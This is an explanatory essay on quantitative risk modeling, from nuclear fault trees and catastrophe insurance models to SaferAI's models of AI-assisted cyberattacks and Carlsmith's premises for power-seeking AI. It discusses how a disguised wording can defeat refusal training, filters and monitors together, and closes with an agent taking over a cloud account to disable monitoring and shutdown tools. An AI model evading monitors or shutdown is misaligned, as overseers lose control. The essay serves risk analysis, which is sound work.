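Until 1966, American regulators could argue that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. Experts then recognized that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment* by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Regulators now needed numbers to argue that meltdowns were improbable. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

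An event tree begins with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree begins with an unwanted outcome and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

In a hypothetical reactor, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if both pumps fail (an AND gate) or if the power fails (an OR gate). Each pump fails 1 time in 20 and the power 1 time in 200. If these failures are independent, the chance that cooling fails is about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.0075. Multiplying by the rate of pipe breaks gives one meltdown in about 130,000 years. Nobody could observe a rate that low directly, but engineers can test pumps to measure how often they fail.

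Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. More surprisingly, they found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had worried about most. According to the study's public summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

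In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The panel concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were thin, and the treatment of failures with a common cause was weak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The study had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, high.

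The later record allows a rough check on the rate. The table leaves out partial meltdowns in small and early plants, and the reactor-years are approximate.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years of operation | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |
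| Damaged cores worldwide (three of them at Fukushima) | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study's estimate | | | 1 in 20,000 |

The study was better at describing how reactors would fail than at estimating how often. Its rate implies a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in American reactors by now, so the American record hardly counts against it. Worldwide, the same rate implies only about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. This suggests that the rate is several times too low, although Rasmussen's team never claimed to cover Chernobyl's very different design or a Japanese coast exposed to tsunamis.

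The three core meltdowns at Fukushima also show why the count matters. One tsunami knocked out the power to all three reactors, so counting them as independent meltdowns would overstate the evidence about the meltdown rate. Before the accident, a model that treated the backup generators as independent would have greatly underestimated the accident's probability.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

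Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against dangerous requests: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that reviews the conversation. Each fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three 5% of the time. It might be a disguised wording that none of them recognizes, because the company built all three on the same language model. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so it must fail on its own in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then:

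0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

All three safeguards fail together about 1 time in 20, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent, and almost all of these joint failures come from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change this rate, while cutting the probability of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 1 in 90.

Testing the safeguards together can reveal a shared weakness, but testing them one at a time can't, because each fails 10% of the time whether or not they share it. In 100 joint trials, the company should expect about five triple failures if the safeguards share the weakness and most likely none if they don't. Once two safeguards have failed, the chance that the third also fails is about 95% if they share the weakness and 10% if they don't.

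Rasmussen's team knew about this problem. For some linked failures, they calculated the joint probability under independence and under complete dependence, then took the geometric mean of the two. For these three safeguards the extremes are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the rule would give 1 in 100, which is still five times too low. The Lewis panel rightly criticized the rule, because nothing about the reactor determined where between the extremes the answer should fall.

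### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI applied this kind of reasoning to the misuse of AI in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the expected yearly harm from one type of attack into four factors:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The modeler first estimates each factor for a world without useful AI, then estimates the uplift, which is the increase in the frequency, success or damage of attacks that comes from using AI. Separating the factors matters because AI might bring in new criminals, speed up existing ones, or help them get past a defense that used to stop them, and each would call for a different response.

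*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. One covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The attack has nine uncertain steps. Without AI, the best guesses for the chance of success are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator privileges, 85% for finding the data, 65% for moving across the network, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for keeping control of the machines, 85% for sending the data out, and 80% for encrypting the firm's systems. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is 6.4%.

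The table shows how this becomes an annual loss. The low and high columns give the report's 5th and 95th percentiles, except for the chance of success and the total. For those two, the low column multiplies all the low values together and the high column multiplies all the high values, which SaferAI did not do.

| | All low | Best guess | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
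| Chance of success | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Harm per success | $0.35 million | about $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Harm per year | $29,000 | $102 million | $16 billion |

If the errors in the inputs are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the extreme totals are very unlikely. If the errors share a cause, such as a general misjudgment of how well small firms defend themselves, the range widens quickly toward the outer columns.

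Several inputs are themselves chains of guesses. To get ten gangs, the modelers started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both break in through software flaws. As a check, they scaled up the model's ransom income to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, against $813 million in recorded ransoms worldwide in 2024. This result is mildly reassuring about the overall scale, but the check isn't independent because it reuses the guess of 700 affiliates.

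To estimate uplift, the modelers tie each factor to one of two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. An estimator judges how likely the gang would be to get through a step if an AI system could do every task up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware model, and a language model playing five invented experts gave them for the other eight models.

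With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine models, most for amateur phishing. It rose further for AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases. In the ransomware models, AI drew more gangs to small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones.

The estimated harm fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large firms. This was partly because the language model expected clumsy AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The language model also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average when much of the baseline average came from a long upper tail. Because the fall is partly a statistical artifact, it is poor evidence that AI made such attacks less harmful.

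The human experts and the language model also disagreed on the one scenario that both estimated. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6 percent on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 percent lower than the humans', and the humans predicted increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

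The models estimate an average annual loss, so even reliable numbers would not give an exceedance curve. The spread around that average reflects how unsure the estimators are about it. A 10% chance that expected damage is above $1 billion a year is different from more than $1 billion of damage in one year out of ten. In the first case a firm could have steady losses every year, while in the second it could have nine quiet years and a ruinous one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that modeling it separately would be better.

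The modelers also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that models covering only some scenarios may give lower bounds on total risk.

### Bayesian networks with defenses and shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, and new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. In the safeguard example, arrows could run from one variable, "the wording is disguised", to all three safeguards. If two safeguards fail, it becomes more likely that the wording is disguised, and therefore that the third will fail too.

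SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too, but fairly simple ones. Each step in the attack depends on the step before it and on a benchmark score. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid even if the steps are related, as long as each probability is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. But the modelers also assume that uncertainties about different factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues object to this because abilities tend to rise together. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling these links takes a lot of work, because five factors have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten factors have forty-five.

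In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a network for a different purpose, to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. Companies' existing thresholds mostly describe what an AI system can do. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker with low to medium skill, and two evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful. The network would combine test results with evidence about attackers, targets and defenses to calculate the probability that the system has crossed the threshold. The white paper uses phishing as its case study.

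The main advantage over SaferAI's approach is that the network includes defenses, so a modeler can estimate how much a better email filter would reduce the risk. But the network needs far more numbers. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities unless the modeler simplifies it, and few of those probabilities would be based on any data. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

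Neither approach has many past cases to draw on, but single cases can already test some assumptions. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in one month. SaferAI's best guesses imply that a ten-person ransomware gang without AI succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is loose, because this criminal stole data without carrying out every step of a ransomware attack, and the case became public because it was remarkable. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the language model's estimates, in which the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of uplift.

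### Loss of control as a chain of premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind for AI systems that escape human control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each one a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
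| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
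| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Readers can dispute each step in his chain, rather than only a single p(doom). His original estimates also give two points on an exceedance curve for this one kind of disaster: about a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070, and a 5% chance of permanent loss of control.

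Reviewers who kept Carlsmith's premises but assigned their own probabilities to them reached very different answers. David Thorstad's overall probability was 0.00002%, and Nate Soares's was above 77%. These differ by a factor of nearly four million, a far wider gap than among the seven estimates of the chance of a 9/11-sized attack, which all used a single terrorism database.

In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with probability distributions. He surveyed people interested in the subject, used their answers to describe the uncertainty about each step, and simulated the chain many times. His headline estimate was about 1.6%, and the risk was below 3% in more than half of the simulations. He argued that most plausible combinations of inputs give a low risk and a minority give a very high one, a pattern that single numbers don't show.

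The pattern is a real insight, but Bates got the lower headline figure largely by summarizing the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small probabilities much more influence than the ordinary average does. Using distributions does not lower the ordinary average if the inputs are independent, because the average of their product then equals the product of their averages, however wide the distributions are. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 2.2%. The ordinary average is the right one for decisions about expected losses, because an insurer that charged for a 2.2% risk would lose money on average.

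Averaging people's answers at each step causes a different error, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. If one forecaster gives each of six steps 90% and another gives each 10%, their totals are 53% and 0.0001%, which average 27%. If an analyst instead averages their answers at every step first, each step becomes 50% and the total is 1.6%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a broader version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of doing so. Silver reached that figure by giving Trump roughly even odds at each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his odds at the sixth should be much better than even. People find it hard to imagine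 properly how much success at the earlier stages should change their estimate. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, and if they put 80% on six steps that each deserve 90%, the combined probability falls from 53% to 26%. Finally, a single chain omits other routes to the same outcome.

One upset doesn't prove that Silver's figure was wrong, and chains don't always err on the low side. A forecaster who overstates every step will get a final probability that is too high. People also tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they don't break it into steps. Having six factors is not enough reason to raise Carlsmith's figure. A better check is to estimate the same outcome with fewer steps, or directly, and investigate any large difference.

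SaferAI has had the same argument about its cyber models. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic says experts would do better if asked directly about the annual damage, because they would then allow for things the chain leaves out, such as a surge of attacks once a method proves profitable. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently, and that only a chain shows where the risk comes from. The critic answers the point about consistency well by noting that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and an organizer who supplies the model hides that disagreement. SaferAI says it would like to use both approaches and compare them, but it has lacked the time and money.

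### What stands in for physics

A hurricane model can simulate a storm that has never occurred because the same physics governs all storms. A reactor model uses the plant's design, which shows what has to fail for an accident to happen, and tests of the parts. The cyber models use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of methods that hackers have used, as a reasonable substitute for the design. In place of physics, they have only benchmark scores and people's opinions of what those scores mean.

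This substitute is weakest for phishing, which had the largest estimated uplift, because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. The modelers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt data, but they admit that the fit is poor. They also found no good match for movement across a network. No known law relates a score on such puzzles to a gang's chance of breaking into a firm, and the relationship could change with every new AI system.

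Ordinary catastrophe models also rely heavily on judgment, especially in their vulnerability functions, but insurers can compare their models with thousands of claims after a storm. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents. In its best check so far, which was small, the modelers secretly changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that he could spot an implausible figure, but not that the other nine were accurate.

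An uplift study, which compares how well people with AI and people without it do at a task, would give better evidence than a benchmark because it measures the effect on the attacker much more directly. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any AI system, while an uplift study is expensive and soon out of date. Researchers also can't recruit a state's best hackers for a trial. A realistic exercise on a simulated company network falls somewhere between a benchmark and an uplift study, and SaferAI plans to add such tests.

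The cyber models don't yet justify the hope, raised by the Reactor Safety Study, that a chain could rank the causes correctly even if its totals are wrong. SaferAI reports that gaining administrator privileges is a greater obstacle than moving across the network for a gang without AI, and that the AI of late 2025 reverses the order. But the best guesses for a gang without AI were a 70% chance of gaining privileges and a 65% chance of moving across the network, which already make moving across the network the harder step. The reported ranking presumably comes from the wide range around the 70%, from 25% to 90%, which pulls down its average. The reported reversal is therefore not a good reason for a defender to move money from one step to the other.

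Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent of the hackers' catalog. It also has no baseline from a world without AI. Carlsmith's premises take the place of both the design and the physics, and the evidence for each premise is mostly argument. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

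## Disasters that catastrophe models misjudged

Hurricane and earthquake modelers have made errors of tens of billions of dollars despite having physics, long records and thousands of insurance claims to work from. The loss estimates they publish just after a disaster, as AIR did after Hurricane Andrew, test only how well they estimate the losses from a known event. The probability they gave the event beforehand is harder to judge, because a rare event can happen even if that probability was correct. Hurricane Katrina mainly exposed errors in the loss estimates, while the Tohoku earthquake exposed an error in the probability.

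### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Hurricane Katrina made landfall in Louisiana on August 29, 2005. The first insured-loss estimates from the three main modeling firms, AIR, RMS and EQECAT, ranged from $9 billion to $26 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter Summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005). Insurance Journal summarized them as $15–25 billion. The estimates rose after the levees around New Orleans broke.

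| Date | Firm | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | EQECAT | $9–16 billion |
| First estimates | RMS | $10–25 billion |
| First estimates | AIR | $12–26 billion |
| August 30 | AIR | $18–25 billion |
| September 2 | RMS | $20–35 billion, without the New Orleans flood |
| September 9 | RMS | $40–60 billion |
| September 28 | AIR | $26.1 billion |
| December 9 | Towers Perrin, a consultancy | $39.9–54.6 billion |

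The final figure was more than $41 billion, according to Lorsolo and Ramanathan's (2015) retrospective on the storm for AIR. That total excludes offshore oil platforms and the federal flood insurance program, which paid another $16.3 billion.

AIR narrowed its range of loss estimates the day after Katrina's landfall, while New Orleans was still flooding. Its last estimate, $26.1 billion, was more than a third too low, although AIR Worldwide (2005) described it as covering wind, surge and flood. *Through the Eye of the Storm*, a retrospective by Verisk, the company that AIR became part of, says that AIR's flood analysis came within 5% of the eventual industry figure. That claim is hard to reconcile with AIR's last estimate unless it refers only to the flooded area.

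RMS's revised range contained the final figure. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that $15–25 billion of the revised estimate came from the New Orleans flood. The midpoint of RMS's estimate rose by about $32 billion after landfall, and the flood explains only about $20 billion of that, so RMS had also underestimated the rest of the damage.

Naik (2025) reports in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* that modelers had assumed New Orleans's levees were stronger than they were. More than 50 levees gave way, power cuts stopped the pumps, and as much as 80% of the city flooded. Lorsolo and Ramanathan later ran a storm like Katrina through a newer AIR model, using the buildings of 2014 and the city's rebuilt defenses. In that model, assuming that the defenses held lowered the insured loss from $59 billion to $46 billion, and the loss including uninsured property from $105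 billion to $71 billion.

Katrina's storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore, was also much higher than its category suggested. Hurricane categories run from 1 to 5 and depend on wind speed. A chart in the RMS presentation *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (Ellingson, 2007) pairs Category 3, Katrina's strength at landfall, with a surge of 9–12 feet, but the water rose more than 28 feet in parts of Mississippi. Katrina had been a Category 5 storm the day before, and its surge fell more slowly than its wind speed. Some models left out surge. AIR's model included surge but not inland flooding, because most insurers didn't cover inland flooding.

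It was uncertain whether insurers would have to pay for the flooding. AIR estimated the total water damage at about $44 billion, but private policies mostly covered wind, and on many streets nobody could tell whether wind or water had wrecked a house. The financial part of the model, normally simple arithmetic, depended partly on how courts would interpret the policies.

Insurers had also given the modelers bad data. They often entered the Mississippi coast's casino barges as normal buildings, according to Business Insurance's *Historic storm helped improve, promote catastrophe models*. The model then applied a vulnerability function for a structure fixed to the ground. Better data would not have solved the whole problem, since InsuranceNewsNet's *Commercial Market Reassessed, Remains Strong Following Katrina* reports that engineers had designed many floating casinos for surges of only 12–16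 feet. Harrah's, a casino company, had $1.5 billion of insured property losses from Katrina and two other hurricanes that year, according to Treasury & Risk's *Climate Change* (2006).

Insurers often had poor data on the property they covered, and the barges were an extreme case. Nacif's *The final blow* reports that AIR examined data from insurers that together held more than half of the US property market, and found doubtful replacement values in the data of about 90% of those insurers. Karen Clark told Naik 20 years later that the data on commercial property were still astonishingly poor.

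Costs kept rising after the flooding stopped. Ellingson attributes this growth to four causes: shortages of labor and materials (known as demand surge), damage that worsens while it waits for repair, laxer checks on claims, and political pressure on insurers to pay for things their policies exclude. Delayed repairs did more harm than the shortages, which most people had expected to matter most. Rain came in through broken roofs that nobody was there to cover, and mold spread in the summer heat. Lorsolo and Ramanathan found no large jump in the labor price index for Louisiana and Mississippi in late 2005, because rebuilding was so slow that builders never faced all the work at once.

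Businesses also lost income, sometimes with hardly any damage to their buildings. AIR's staff telephoned hotels to ask why their claims were so large, and learned that many had stayed closed because the whole region had shut down. In the Towers Perrin presentation *Hurricane Katrina*, Collins (2005) put business interruption losses at $6–9 billion.

Modelers had already considered hurricanes as costly as Katrina, which cost insurers $41 billion. Collins called it "perhaps a one-in-fifty-year event" and estimated that the Florida hurricane of 1926 would have cost insurers $65 billion at 2005 values. Clark argues that insurers focused too much on the probable maximum loss, a single point on the exceedance curve, and overlooked concentrations of property in places that had little effect on that figure. An insurer could therefore have estimated its national losses reasonably well while misjudging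 its losses on the Gulf Coast.

The modelers then made many changes to their models. RMS recalibrated its model on $25 billion of claims, and AIR built a new method for business interruption. In AIR's later hurricane model, each New Orleans levee has some probability of failing even when the water is below the level it was designed for. Modelers also raised their five-year forecasts of hurricane rates, but those forecasts turned out to be wrong. They misjudged flooding again in 2024, when Hurricane Helene flooded the mountains of North Carolina. A broker quoted by Naik said traditional models had concentrated on the coast.

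### The Tohoku earthquake, 2011

The Japanese government publishes a map of the probability of strong shaking in each part of the country. Off Tohoku, in the northeast, one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another at the Japan Trench. The mapmakers divided the trench there into segments and assumed that neighboring segments would not break together. They estimated a 99% probability of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years in the segment off Miyagi.

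On March 11, 2011, five segments of the fault off northeastern Japan broke at once in a magnitude 9 earthquake. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, calculate that the earthquake released about 150 times the energy of the one the hazard mapmakers expected. The tsunami passed over 10-meter sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. In the city of Kamaishi, which had a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died. Many of them had time to leave but thought they were safe.

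Commercial modelers assumed similar maximum magnitudes. RMS's *Estimating Insured Losses from the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011) gives the previously accepted maximum for that part of the trench as 8.3. In Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013), EQECAT's product manager said that government scientists had assumed 8.4 and that her firm had modeled magnitudes up to 8.75. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that just after the earthquake, EQECAT had called it at least eight times stronger than any it had modeled there for the next 30 years. In terms of energy, a factor of eight fits a maximum of 8.4, whereas a magnitude 9 earthquake releases only about 2.4 times as much energy as one of 8.75. The 8.75 maximum may have applied to a longer period.

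A model that caps earthquake magnitude gives any larger earthquake a probability of zero, however many simulations are run. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, though, earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more should be about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 8 or more.

The ceiling on earthquake magnitude off Tohoku was supported by a theory. In 1980, seismologists compared the largest known earthquakes at different trenches and found magnitude 9 only where young crust was sinking quickly. The crust off Tohoku is old, so the theory implied a lower maximum there. The theory made physical sense, but it rested on very few events, since the world has fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake per decade and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake should have refuted the theory, because it reached magnitude 9.3 at a trench where the theory predicted a maximum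 of about 8.

Geologists had also published signs of a huge tsunami in Tohoku in the year 869, and satellite measurements showed more strain building up on the trench than the mapmakers had assumed, but the mapmakers had not yet used either. Missing data was therefore only part of the failure, although Stein and colleagues concede that nobody could have used the satellite data to predict how large an earthquake would come, or when.

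Once the earthquake had happened, the modelers estimated its total cost fairly well. RMS put the economic loss at $200–300 billion three days after the earthquake, and the Japanese government published almost the same range ten days later. Insured losses were harder to estimate. Insurance Journal (2011) listed estimates of $21–34 billion from RMS, which included life insurance, $20–30 billion from AIR and $12–25 billion from EQECAT. Reinsurers later put insured losses at roughly $35–40 billion, though the figures may not cover exactly the same policies.

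AIR Worldwide added a full tsunami model after finding that tsunami damage made up 15–25% of the insured loss from the Tohoku earthquake, according to its *Modeling Japan Earthquake Risk Post-Tohoku*. AIR also found that wooden buildings were more vulnerable than it had thought. EQECAT began to reconsider its maximum earthquake magnitude for similar trenches worldwide.

### The Thai floods, 2011

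In 2011, months of heavy monsoon rain flooded the plains north of Bangkok, including seven large industrial estates. The World Bank estimated the damage and lost output at about $46 billion. Insurers lost about $12–16 billion, an unusually large amount for a flood in Thailand, which few of them had treated as a major risk.

The big modeling firms had no flood model for Thailand, so there is no estimate to compare with the loss from the 2011 floods. An insurer that added up its modeled risks would have counted Thai floods as zero. Japanese manufacturers had spent years moving factories to the industrial estates that flooded, and Thailand made a large share of the world's hard disk drives. When the factories stopped, computer makers elsewhere ran short of drives, and car plants on other continents ran short of parts.

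Some of those companies had insurance for contingent business interruption, which pays when a disaster at a supplier stops the customer's work. The insurer often did not know who the suppliers were or whether they were on a flood plain. In 2008 a manager at the reinsurer Munich Re had already told Nacif that models could not explicitly handle such claims, and in April 2011 RMS named them as the greatest uncertainty in its Tohoku estimate. By then, Toyota had announced closures at all its North American factories because it lacked Japanese parts.

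Modeling firms built flood models for Thailand over the following years, and insurers limited how much flood cover they sold there. These models map flood depths, but an insurer also needs a list of its customers' suppliers.

### The Christchurch earthquakes, 2010–2011

New Zealand's best-known faults are far from Christchurch. In September 2010, a previously unknown fault west of the city caused a magnitude 7.1 earthquake. The following February, a magnitude 6.3 aftershock struck almost beneath the city center and killed 185 people. Stein and colleagues report that the aftershock shook the ground harder than the national hazard map had predicted for the next 10,000 years.

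Two more damaging earthquakes followed in June and December 2011. A standard event set treats each earthquake as a separate event that strikes undamaged buildings. In Christchurch, later earthquakes hit houses that earlier ones had cracked, and insurers argued for years over which event had caused which damage. The answer affected who paid, because the public insurer covered each home up to a limit per event and private insurers paid the rest.

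Much of the worst damage in Christchurch came from liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, sandy soil behave like a liquid. Houses sank and tilted even where their walls had survived, and the government later bought out whole neighborhoods. The modeling firm AIR used findings from Christchurch when it added liquefaction to its earthquake model for Japan in 2013.

The insurance terms then increased insurers' losses. Lynch (2019), in *Catastrophe Models*, points out that many policies promised full replacement to the current building code with no upper limit, so rebuilding could cost more than the sum the insurer had on file. The public insurer also had to expand its claims staff from 49 to 1,000 in a month.

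### Can one earthquake refute a hazard map?

Stein and colleagues attribute the failures of hazard maps to bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck. The Tohoku map had the first three: a wrong theory of where giant earthquakes occur, an assumption that fault segments break separately, and an earthquake record that was too short and partly ignored. The paper also cites the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which killed more than 80,000 people in China, and the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Both occurred on faults that mapmakers had rated as low hazard because there had been little recent activity on them.

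The mapmakers' best defense is that they were unlucky. The Japanese map gave parts of Tohoku less than a 0.1% chance of damaging shaking (level "6-lower") within 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years. That shaking came within two years. But if Japan consisted of 1,000 independent areas, each with a 0.1% chance, one of them on average would get such shaking every 30 years even if the map were perfect. Iervolino (2013), in *Probabilities and Fallacies*, argues on such grounds that a single earthquake can neither validate nor refute a hazard map. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, add that the critics confused records of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake.

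One event can still change the odds between two explanations. Suppose that before 2011 a seismologist gave a 95% probability to the map's rate for Tohoku and 5% to such shaking occurring about once in 1,000 years, as the tsunami of 869 would suggest. The earthquake was 30 times as likely under the second rate, so the seismologist should afterwards give that rate a probability of about 61%. The bad-luck defense is therefore weak wherever someone had a plausible alternative in advance, as geologists did in Tohoku.

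Stein and colleagues also reply that there have been too many surprises for luck to explain. They cite a worldwide study in which large earthquakes after 1999 often shook the ground much harder than the global hazard map had predicted. They admit that this is a biased test, since it looks only at places where a large earthquake happened. A fair one would include all the places where nothing did. They propose to score a map against a simple reference map that spreads the hazard evenly over the region:

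skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the map) / (mean squared error of the reference map)

A map with a negative score is worse than one made with no local knowledge, and they suspect the Japanese map would have scored below zero.

Salditch, Stein and colleagues compared hazard maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France with records of past shaking in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (2024). All five maps seemed to predict too much shaking. According to PreventionWeb's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*, the team traced the gap mainly to the equations that convert between two measures of shaking, rather than to the hazard models. This is evidence against the idea that hazard maps generally understate the danger, but it is less reassuring about events like Tohoku, which are too rare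 to have much effect on such a comparison.

Mapmakers also tend to raise their hazard estimates for a place after an earthquake they failed to anticipate there. After the Haiti earthquake, a new map showed four times as much hazard as the old one on the fault that had just broken. Stein and colleagues compare this to shooting at a barn and then drawing the target around the bullet holes.

### The Los Angeles fires, 2025

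In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed large parts of the Los Angeles area. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) says the fires "fell within the modeled range". It puts the economic loss at $53–65 billion, of which insurers covered 65–70%, or about $34–46 billion. Munich Re, which doesn't sell the model, estimated an insured loss of about $40 billion.

That supports Verisk's figure for the size of the loss, but it is little evidence that its model is accurate. Verisk's catalog has 100,000 simulated years, so nearly any fire would fall within its range, just as Hurricane Andrew fell within the range of AIR's. The claim would be much stronger evidence if it came with the annual probability that Verisk gave, before 2025, to a $40 billion wildfire loss. Verisk also has a commercial interest in its model being seen as accurate, because California has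 started to let insurers use catastrophe models to set wildfire premiums.

The estimates made just after the fires are a better test. Verisk estimated $28–35 billion. Moody's, which now owns RMS, estimated $20–30 billion, and the data company CoreLogic estimated $35–45 billion. Only CoreLogic's range contained Munich Re's figure. The errors were smaller than after Katrina, but most of the firms' estimates were again too low.

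### Five kinds of error, and their counterparts in AI

A peril missing from a catastrophe model, such as flooding in Thailand, adds nothing to the modeled loss in any simulated year. SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks have a similar gap. Each begins with a human attacker, so none covers an AI agent that mistakenly wipes a company's databases while doing an ordinary job.

A model that includes the right perils can still give wrong estimates if its exposure data are wrong. An insurer might list a hospital's appointment system as ordinary software, much as other insurers listed barges as buildings, even though the system stops working whenever one AI developer's service does. The insurer would then leave the hospital out of its estimate of losses from an outage at that developer.

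Capped severity is harder to spot, because recorded events usually fall within the cap until the disaster happens. The most capable AI system that SaferAI's models can represent is one that can do every task in two hacking benchmarks. A much more capable system would get the same perfect score and the same estimated uplift, so the models cannot represent its greater capability, just as the Japanese map did not allow for a magnitude 9 earthquake.

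A disaster can disable several defenses at once. In New Orleans, the storm that broke the levees also cut the power to the pumps. An AI company might run its agents, the software that monitors them and the tool for shutting them down on a single cloud account. A person or agent that took over that account could switch off both the monitoring software and the shutdown tool.

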